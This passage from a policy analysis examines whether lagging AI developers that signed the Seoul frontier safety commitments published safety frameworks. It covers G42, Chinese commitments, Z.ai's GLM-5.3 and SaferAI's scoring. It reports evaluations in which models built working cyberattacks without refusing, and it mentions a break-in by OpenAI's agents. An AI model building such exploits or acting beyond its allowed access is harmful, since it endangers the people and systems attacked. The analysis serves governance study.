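The Chinese commitments also changed. Leading institutions used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. The association updated the commitments in July 2025, and five companies that had not signed the first version signed the new one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes a new clause on assessing the risk that people will abuse AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. The clause brings the Chinese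 commitments slightly closer to the Seoul commitments, but it falls well short of setting a risk threshold.

### Did Seoul cause the Chinese commitments?

The evidence that the Seoul commitments influenced the Chinese text is mostly its timing and wording. The text came seven months after the summit, and its drafters almost certainly knew of the commitments, because the people behind them had approached Chinese companies beforehand. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also says that the two texts closely match, and describes Chinese developers as adapting measures pioneered abroad.

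But China had its own reasons to act. Since August 2023, its regulations have required many generative AI providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In September 2024, two official bodies published a framework on AI risks that covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The industry alliance had also been writing pledges long before the Seoul summit.

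Much of the shared material is also older than the Seoul summit. The White House commitments of July 2023 already included red-teaming, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and a promise to use AI on society's greatest challenges. The Chinese drafters included a version of each. They could have taken these ideas from Washington, Seoul or both, and anyone listing good practices in 2024 would probably have thought of red-teaming anyway. The drafters left out a threshold tied to a promise to stop, which would have been much stronger evidence of borrowing from Seoul.

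Most likely, the Seoul commitments provided some of the wording and perhaps the occasion, while Chinese politics determined the content. Even so, having lagging developers sign may not have made a difference, because the alliance could have borrowed from a text that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed. Zhipu is the obvious link, since it signed both sets, but Singer does not describe it as having any part in the drafting. It is plausible that an international list with a Chinese company on it was easier to borrow from than an all-American one would have been, but nobody seems to have documented this.

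The idea of thresholds did reach China by another route. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI released a model framework for Chinese developers. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and it covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Its recommended tests include LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that Anthropic has also used. The framework is better evidence that safety practice spreads than the industry commitments are, because its structure and tests are distinctive. But the laboratory never signed the Seoul commitments, so this case supports publishing good examples and tests more than collecting signatures.

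### G42's framework and the people who helped to write it

G42 announced its safety framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. It credited METR and SaferAI with helping to shape the framework's governance and its plans for limiting risk. This is the clearest case of safety practice spreading to a developer far behind the frontier, because G42 named the outside groups that helped.

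G42's framework initially covers two dangers, biological threats and offensive cyberattacks. The biological threshold covers help for beginners as well as help with designing new and much more destructive weapons. The cyberattack threshold is the ability to automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. In its press release, G42 also claimed a threshold for risks from autonomous decision-making, but its summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

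G42 first tests its models with inexpensive benchmarks, some public and some its own. If a G42 model scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold for a dangerous ability, G42 presumes its own is too. Otherwise, if the benchmarks cannot rule out the ability, it runs more thorough tests. G42 has also promised to draw out a model's full abilities, which may include testing it in Arabic or Hindi if it was built for those languages.

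The presumption is a sensible shortcut for a company behind the frontier, because the company can rely on expensive testing that someone else has already done. METR's template for lagging developers similarly has them compare their model's general abilities with those of a model that has already been tested. There is no evidence that G42 used the template, but the resemblance is unsurprising because METR advised the company. The presumption can fail, though, because a model can do worse than another on public benchmarks and still be better at something dangerous, especially if its developer trained it on specialised data.

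Once G42 knows what a model can do, it chooses from four levels of safeguards on use and four levels of security. The lowest level of each requires nothing new. At the second level, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably, and criminals or terrorists should be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If G42 cannot provide the safeguards on use that a model needs, it must restrict deployment, and if it cannot provide the security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. When a model reaches a threshold, G42 will add a higher threshold that requires stronger measures, such as those at the third level.

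A board of four executives oversees all this: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. It reviews the company's most capable models, investigates reports that staff have broken the rules, and refers serious cases to the executive leadership committee. Every member works for G42, so the main outside checks are a yearly external review and a yearly public transparency report. G42 planned to set up the governance and basic security in the first six months, expand testing and monitoring in the next six, and keep improving after that.

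G42 had reasons besides safety to want a respectable framework. The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) noted that Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the company a month before the Seoul summit. In the week that G42 announced its framework, the president of the United Arab Emirates was in Paris to announce an investment in a large AI campus in France. The National (2025) also quoted G42's responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, as saying that a separate project, a responsible-AI foundation with Microsoft and a university in Abu Dhabi, "differentiates us from the rest of the world". Neither article shows that Microsoft or the French government asked for the framework, but a company in G42's position benefits from looking responsible to foreign partners. This resembles the motive in Finnemore and Sikkink's second stage.

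The case suggests that a company without a frontier model can write a fairly complete framework if it can call on people who have seen others do it. But access to examples is not enough. Cohere chose not to set thresholds for catastrophic risks, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks had been public for more than a year when it published its own. Outside experts can help only if a company already wants a framework of the usual kind.

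There are also few such experts. If the same two non-profits advise many companies, the companies' frameworks will share both good ideas and gaps. SaferAI also grades companies on their risk management, so when it scores G42, it is partly grading its own advice.

### Copying the document without the practice

One objection is that companies can adopt safety documents much more easily than safety practices. METR and SaferAI can help a company draft a threshold in a few weeks, but they cannot give it a testing team or managers who are willing to delay a profitable model.

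Some evidence from China supports the objection. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them. It also cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Some may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders can still confirm far less than the companies endorse.

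As METR quotes it, G42's framework describes its two highest security levels in nearly the same terms. Both should resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal a model's weights, but only the third level, not the fourth and highest, also mentions key algorithmic secrets. It is hard to see what a security team would do differently at the fourth level. The full document may make the distinction elsewhere, but wording like this is easy to leave in place when nobody expects to use the higher levels soon.

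Supporters reply that publishing a safety policy lets other people hold the company to it. An employee at G42 who thinks a model needs more testing can cite the company's own rules to the board. A customer can ask for the external review before signing a contract. Regulators can compare what the company wrote with what it did, and in California they can fine a large frontier developer for violating its own framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* was an early attempt to help governments, academics and civil society judge these documents, which they can do only if companies publish them.

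Whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments depends partly on how specific the document is. G42 promised named officials, a yearly report and a timetable, so outsiders can check whether each exists. The Chinese commitments are much harder to check because they refer to a "baseline" without defining it. Outsiders also need some power over the company. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, METR's policy director could publicly criticise the change because the old text was available for comparison, but Anthropic had still made the change. A lagging developer that depends on a few large partners, as G42 does on Microsoft, may be easier to influence, but only if those partners care about the framework.

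### Telling diffusion from coincidence

Timing is some evidence that signing caused companies to publish safety frameworks. Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 around the Paris summit, which was the deadline for signatories to publish. All twelve companies that METR counted as having a framework in December 2025 had signed the Seoul commitments.

Only four of the twelve lagging developers had a framework by then: Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic. Magic's framework may not have resulted from signing. METR lists it before Naver's, which came out in August 2024. If that list is in order of publication, as it appears to be, Magic wrote its framework at least five months before it joined the Seoul list. In that case, signing could have led to at most three of the frameworks, and some of those companies might have written one anyway.

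A fairer test would compare similar companies that did and did not sign, and a rough version is possible in China. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not. None of the six appears in METR's count, so signing made no visible difference to whether they published a framework. Six companies under one government are too few to settle the matter, particularly as all six had signed the Chinese commitments. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that signing is enough to make a company adopt the practice.

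Better evidence would come from what companies do. If signing spreads practice, then after joining, signatories should begin testing for dangerous capabilities sooner than similar companies that stayed out, and spend more on it. Drafts and correspondence could show whether a company took a threshold from another company's framework or arrived at it alone. Researchers could also repeat Concordia AI's survey of published test results in other countries fairly easily, listing signatories and non-signatories separately.

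Tracking companies after attention has moved on would also help show whether signing changed their practice. A company that has taken up the practice will keep testing each new model and revise its framework as it learns, while one that wrote its framework to please a summit's hosts has little reason to maintain it. Naver revised its framework in 2026, but the changes moved it further from those of the frontier companies.

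## Whether lagging developers catch up, and whether a framework prepares them

Capability thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances, so a company whose models keep improving will eventually reach them, even if it never catches the leaders. Supporters of wide membership therefore want lagging developers to write frameworks early. Writing one early is worthwhile only if the company is likely to reach a threshold and having the framework changes what it does then.

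### How far behind the best open-weight developers are

Researchers usually measure a model's lag as the number of months between its release and that of the first leading model that did as well. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

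The most detailed comparison of cyber skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. (Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu.) On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected company.

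*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also puts the model four months behind on cyber skills, but six months behind overall.

| Measured by | Model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
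| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Small errors in the scores can change these figures by months. In Epoch AI's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, almost the same as the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Two more points, which is less than the margin of error on each score, would have put it closer to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and cut the lag to less than five months.

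A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability if the leaders have just made a jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had a similar score. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

Developers tend to rate their own models more generously than outside evaluators do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's private programming test, whose questions could not have leaked into training data, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

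The short lags apply to only a handful of companies. Epoch AI's average tracks the best open-weight models at any given time, and the British institute chose models that might lead the open-weight field. The table gives no lag for Cohere, Naver, G42 or Samsung, and it would be a mistake to assume that they are also four months behind. Some lagging signatories are probably years behind, and a few no longer train models comparable to the best.

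### When a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models at its "High" level of cyber ability. The first release OpenAI treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber, one with comparable skills should have appeared between early June and early September 2026.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and AISI found that it did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on the short tasks. It did worse on the long attack, which suggests that June may be too early a date for Z.ai matching GPT-5.3-Codex. Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, and Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That puts it level with the frontier of mid-January to mid-February, about when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. The estimate therefore holds up fairly well with either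 model.

Neither model would necessarily meet OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI applied the High label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without having shown that the model met the threshold.

The lag may also change. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match them. Adding the estimated lag to April would give a date between August and November 2026. One benchmark offers some support for the early end of that range. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2. The two ran the test differently, but their scores for Claude Opus 4.8 were within two points of each other. However,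 this is only one benchmark, and Z.ai tested its own model.

By August the leaders had improved again. In Z.ai's own comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0 on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5. If the Seoul commitments cover only models that match the best available at the time, GLM-5.3 probably falls outside them, although it can do things that led OpenAI to add safeguards in February. Similarly, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's newer voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed frontier models but not, so far, open-source ones.

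A lagging model can be more dangerous than a frontier one. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A closed developer can monitor its users, ban some of them and fix a weakness once someone finds it, but an open-weight developer loses these options when it publishes the weights.

Lagging models are often cheaper too. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

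### What became of the companies that signed

Of the twelve lagging developers on the Seoul list, Z.ai has come closest to the frontier. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth about $65 billion. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, but a company with that market value can afford a testing team.

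MiniMax also closed much of the gap, at least for a time. Its M2 model, released in October 2025, had the highest score of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. By August 2026 MiniMax may have slipped. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with models from its Chinese rivals Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not MiniMax. This is weak evidence, because companies often choose comparisons that flatter them.

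Mistral has kept training general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute calls it the top European AI company. Z.ai's comparison also leaves out Mistral.

Cohere and Naver have stayed behind the frontier, partly by choice, because neither needs the world's best model to make money from business software or online services. If either reaches a dangerous threshold, it will probably be because training a model that capable has become cheap, or because the company has built on another developer's model.

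Inflection and 01.AI had largely stopped competing to build frontier models before they signed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. It signed the Seoul commitments two months later. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models. The UK government added it to the list of signatories the next month, and by March it was building products on DeepSeek's models. Neither company had much to prepare for unless it returned to building frontier models.

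Most of these companies have not caught up, which is a poor record for a policy of preparing them to do so. But it would have been hard to pick the right ones in advance. In early 2024, Mistral and Inflection were both claiming results close to GPT-4's, and someone predicting which lagging developers would soon need a framework might well have named those two ahead of Zhipu. If governments cannot predict who will catch up, it is reasonable to ask all lagging developers to adopt a framework, provided that the request adds little burden and that the companies that do catch up have really prepared.

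### What Z.ai did when its model became dangerous

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of how prepared a lagging signatory is once it has closed much of the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more.

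The delay gave defenders a short head start. But Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and the model's page later showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month. The company acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits.

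Two weeks was probably too short. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone can often see the fix before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks on people who had not yet received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Z.ai also seems to have misjudged how quickly the danger was growing. The company wrote in *GLM-5.3* (2026), the notes that accompany the model, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the training that follows the long and expensive first stage. In the two months between the releases, Z.ai's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4. According to Axios, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, so it must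 have expected some improvement, but the speed may have surprised it.

In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's tests, refusing none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

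A published framework might not have changed Z.ai's decision, but it would at least have made the company consider whether GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Under G42's rules, for example, a company could not publish the weights of a model that needed the second level of security. Z.ai had published no framework when it released GLM-5.2 that June, so outsiders couldn't tell what test result, if any, would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private.

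There is also a case for publishing the weights of capable models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards prevented American models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. A developer could reasonably side with either argument, but it would weigh them better before it had a launch date.

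### Do signatories do better than companies that stayed out?

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index allows a small comparison between two lagging developers that signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai and Mistral, and two that did not but are otherwise fairly similar, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with 4.0 equal to an A.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Signed China's commitments | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment |
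|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 0.88 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 | F |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | 0.87 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | 0.47 | F |

The two signatories average 0.61 and the other two 0.67, so signing does not seem to have helped. All four companies failed the index's risk assessment section, and those grades are more informative than the overall scores because they are based on tests companies have carried out, not on what they have promised.

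None of the four had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Its reviewers gave them a little credit for signing relevant commitments, so the signatories' scores may be slightly too high.

A comparison of four companies can prove very little, however. Four companies form six possible pairs, so even if signing had no effect, the two signatories would have a one-in-six chance of being the two highest scorers. The actual gap of 0.06 is much smaller than the 0.55 gap between Z.ai and Mistral.

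The groups also differ in other ways. Three of the companies are Chinese, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Without Mistral, the comparison looks better for signing, since Z.ai is level with Alibaba and well ahead of DeepSeek. Z.ai was also the only one of the four to answer the institute's survey, which itself earns credit and gives the reviewers more information.

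Alibaba and DeepSeek both signed China's commitments, so they are not true outsiders either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but DeepSeek did not publish the results. If this is true, DeepSeek has done some of the testing that the Seoul commitments were meant to encourage without joining them, and it still received an F.

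Change over time is a little more informative. Z.ai's overall grade fell from D in the winter 2025 edition to D-minus in July 2026, while its models got much better. The reviewers credited it with a dedicated safety team and some ability to respond to incidents, but criticised it for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance, which the report describes as "complete passivity".

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which did not sign at Seoul. British and American government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks, though still well behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building attacks. GLM-5.2, whose developer did sign, was much the same in this respect.

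The evidence is patchy on whether the lagging signatories have since published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral among the signatories without one in December 2025. Six months later, the institute's reviewers still found none from Z.ai or Mistral. They urged both companies to publish one and said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

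Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee readiness either. xAI has a framework with thresholds but scored 0.65 overall, below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions. For risk assessment, xAI got a D-minus, slightly better than Z.ai and Alibaba.

### When early preparation pays off

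The best argument for starting early is that some safeguards take a long time to build. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests that a company estimate when its models will reach a threshold and work backwards to decide how many people it needs. It quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. A company cannot hire a security team in the two weeks before a launch, and nobody knows how to build a model that resists every attempt to trick it into helping with weapons.

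A lagging developer has the advantage of being able to watch the leaders. When OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber capability, a company five months behind has about five months' notice. Whether this is enough depends on how long the company takes to build its own safeguards.

If preparations take twelve months, a company five months behind has to start seven months before the leaders reach the threshold, when nobody has yet seen a model that dangerous. A company two years behind could wait until a year after the leaders reach it. Early preparation therefore matters most for companies close behind the leaders, like Z.ai, and a company far behind can usually put it off.

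Waiting is risky because the lag may shrink. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber skills for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in 2026. A company can also speed up suddenly by hiring a rival's researchers or starting from a strong model that someone else has published.

For an open-weight developer, the most important safeguard is keeping the weights private, which takes no time to build. An early framework would help in a different way. The company can decide calmly what result would make it hold the weights back if it does so two years before a launch, rather than two weeks before, when customers are waiting and investors are watching its share price.

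Critics reply that a framework written that far ahead will be out of date when the company needs it. This is true of the tests. Cybench, one of the hacking benchmarks that appear in companies' frameworks, was a respectable choice in 2024, but by July 2026 CAISI listed it among its "historical" benchmarks, which it uses mainly to compare models over time. Newer tests are becoming less useful too. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, *GLM-5.3* reports scores of 84.5 for Z.ai's model, 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company relying on that test alone would conclude that the three were equally dangerous, even though ExploitBench separates them by more than 20 points.

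Testing schedules also become outdated. A company could have missed the whole jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 if it tested its models every three months, as Naver once planned to, or only when it trained a new base model.

Thresholds last longer than tests, so a company could keep the same thresholds for years while replacing the tests it uses to check them. The European Union's code of practice also requires developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest level of risk they have defined. A lagging developer that updated this estimate with every release would notice when its models were getting close to that level.

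But someone has to update a framework, and lagging developers have less reason to do so than the leaders, whose models keep reaching their frameworks' thresholds. By December 2025, METR listed updates to four of the twelve published frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and none to a lagging developer's.

A lagging developer that copies the latest frameworks could also copy a clause that lets it relax its own rules. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complain that the leading companies no longer have to apply their rules strictly if competitors do not follow similar ones. When a company reaches a threshold late, another developer will usually have already released a comparable model with weak safeguards. If the late company's framework contains such a clause, the company may have an excuse to ignore the framework as soon as it applies.

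## Whether lagging signatories kept their promises

Every Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but a year later most of the lagging developers had not done so. Critics suspect that their signatures were compliance theatre, meaning signing or publishing that earns a company credit for safety without changing what it does.

### Telling theatre from a broken promise

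The UK government publicly praised all sixteen original signatories, so it is easy to show that they got credit. It is much harder to show that their conduct stayed the same. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the "illusion" of significant action while a company changes nothing. They want each company to report what it did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether this differs from what it would have done anyway.

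A missing framework shows that a company broke its promise, but it is weaker evidence that the promise was theatre. The company may have run tests without writing about them, or it may have stopped building the kind of model that a framework would cover. Stronger signs of theatre are a framework that only describes what the company was already doing, or one that the company ignores when it has a model to release. The most convincing evidence would be that signatories behaved no better than similar companies that had not signed. Supporters of wide membership could answer the charge by pointing to a release that a lagging developer delayed or restricted because its framework required it.

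One of the clearest cases of a signatory ignoring its own framework comes from a frontier company, so such gaps are not limited to lagging developers. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An early draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version of the framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained them. METR still counts that version among the frameworks with thresholds, though xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" thresholds.

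### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises for an outsider to check. METR's December 2025 list of the signatories' frameworks agrees with the count in the March 2026 revision of Stelling and colleagues' study.

| What the company had published | At the frontier or with the means to reach it | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver |
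| Something narrower | None | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | None | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (Z.ai) |

All eight companies in the frontier group published a framework, compared with four of the twelve lagging developers. Some writers count six defaulters and others eight, depending on how they treat IBM and Samsung. METR says that IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and that Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on phones and other user devices. Signatories agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks, according to the Seoul text reproduced by AGORA. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight defaulters, which fits if neither document qualifies, and that seems the better reading. Of the cases in the record, IBM's comes closest to a company presenting existing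 practices as fulfilling a new promise, although IBM may never have claimed that its document was a framework.

The result depends a little on which companies belong in the frontier group. If it includes only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all five frontier companies published, as did seven of the other fifteen. The publication rate outside the frontier group then rises from 33 to 47 percent, because Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are now counted there.

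The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the twelve signatories that published had been picked at random from the twenty, the probability that they would include all eight companies in the larger frontier group would be about 1 in 250, and about 1 in 20 for all five in the smaller group. The first figure is somewhat suspect, because anyone sorting the companies into groups today already knows which ones published.

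Some of the eight were late. NVIDIA joined only three days before the summit opened, and an older copy of METR's list shows NVIDIA as a signatory without a framework and xAI with only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the summit opened. It found that ten had not met every part of the promise, and it gave six of those an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The F grades probably went to the six original signatories that had published no full framework, counting IBM and Samsung. If so, the other four, including Meta and xAI, had published something inadequate.

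The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to write safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year. But the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 arrived in the same year, so the later frameworks may be a response to regulation more than to the Seoul commitments.

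The Seoul text also asks for thresholds, which makes the lagging developers' record look worse, because two of their four frameworks have none.

By late 2026 the record had, if anything, worsened. Naver revised its framework in July, moving it away from severe risks. Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in early June, and in August The Next Web reported that Z.ai had not answered a journalist's questions. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but the delay does not seem to have followed from any published rule. The March 2026 count appears to be the latest for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

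Inflection and 01.AI deserve a different judgement from the other four companies without any framework. Both had largely stopped competing at the frontier before they signed, so a framework from either would have had little to govern. Excluding them improves the lagging developers' record to four out of ten. But their signatures also look rather more like a show than the others' do, because each company joined a list of frontier developers when it had little prospect of being one.

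Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral have much less of an excuse. All three went on training general-purpose models, and they could have adapted any of a dozen published examples. According to CAISI, Z.ai was planning a second stock market listing, in Shanghai, by July 2026, so lack of money doesn't plausibly explain why it published nothing. It may have had other reasons, such as preferring to follow Chinese government guidance, but it knew China's rules when it made the promise to the British and South Korean governments.

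### How SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks

A company that publishes a framework has technically kept its promise, but the framework may not commit it to much. In the most detailed attempt to measure this, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with security and safeguards on use, for example), and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

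One researcher did the initial scoring under the first three headings, and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for a partial treatment with few details, and 50 for a moderately complete one. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The team weighted the criteria by importance and published its reasons for all 780 scores.

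| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 (lagging) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
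| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic (lagging) | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver (lagging) | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere (lagging) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The frontier group averages 22 percent and the four lagging developers average 13 percent. If the frontier group is limited to five companies, the averages are 25 and 15 percent. No company scores well, but one that copied the best provision from any framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, far more than Anthropic.

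The lagging developers come closest to the frontier group on governance, where G42 is second only to Anthropic, and Naver scores higher than Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. This is not very surprising, since a company can appoint a committee and describe its duties without having a powerful model or a staff of biologists. The gap is widest on treating risks, where a good score requires a company to specify its security and safeguards in some detail.

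G42's third place is weak evidence for wide membership because SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to it, and Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says that SaferAI, which he founded, co-wrote it. Campos also co-authored the Stelling study, which takes its criteria from a risk management framework of which he was the lead author. A document that SaferAI helped draft would naturally cover what SaferAI looks for. Without G42, the lagging developers average only 10 percent.

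The score isn't necessarily inflated, since expert help can improve a framework. METR's simpler inventory supports the high ranking. It checks for nine elements, such as thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for halting development. G42's framework contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Magic's has seven, Naver's first framework has five and Cohere's has four, while xAI's has six and NVIDIA's has five. However, METR also advised G42, so its inventory is not an independent check. The inventory also records only whether an element is present, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one.

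The SaferAI averages also leave out every company that published nothing. If those eight lagging developers counted as zero, the average for all twelve would fall to about 4 percent. That figure slightly underrates IBM and Samsung, whose narrower documents would probably earn a few points, but it better reflects what wide membership had produced.

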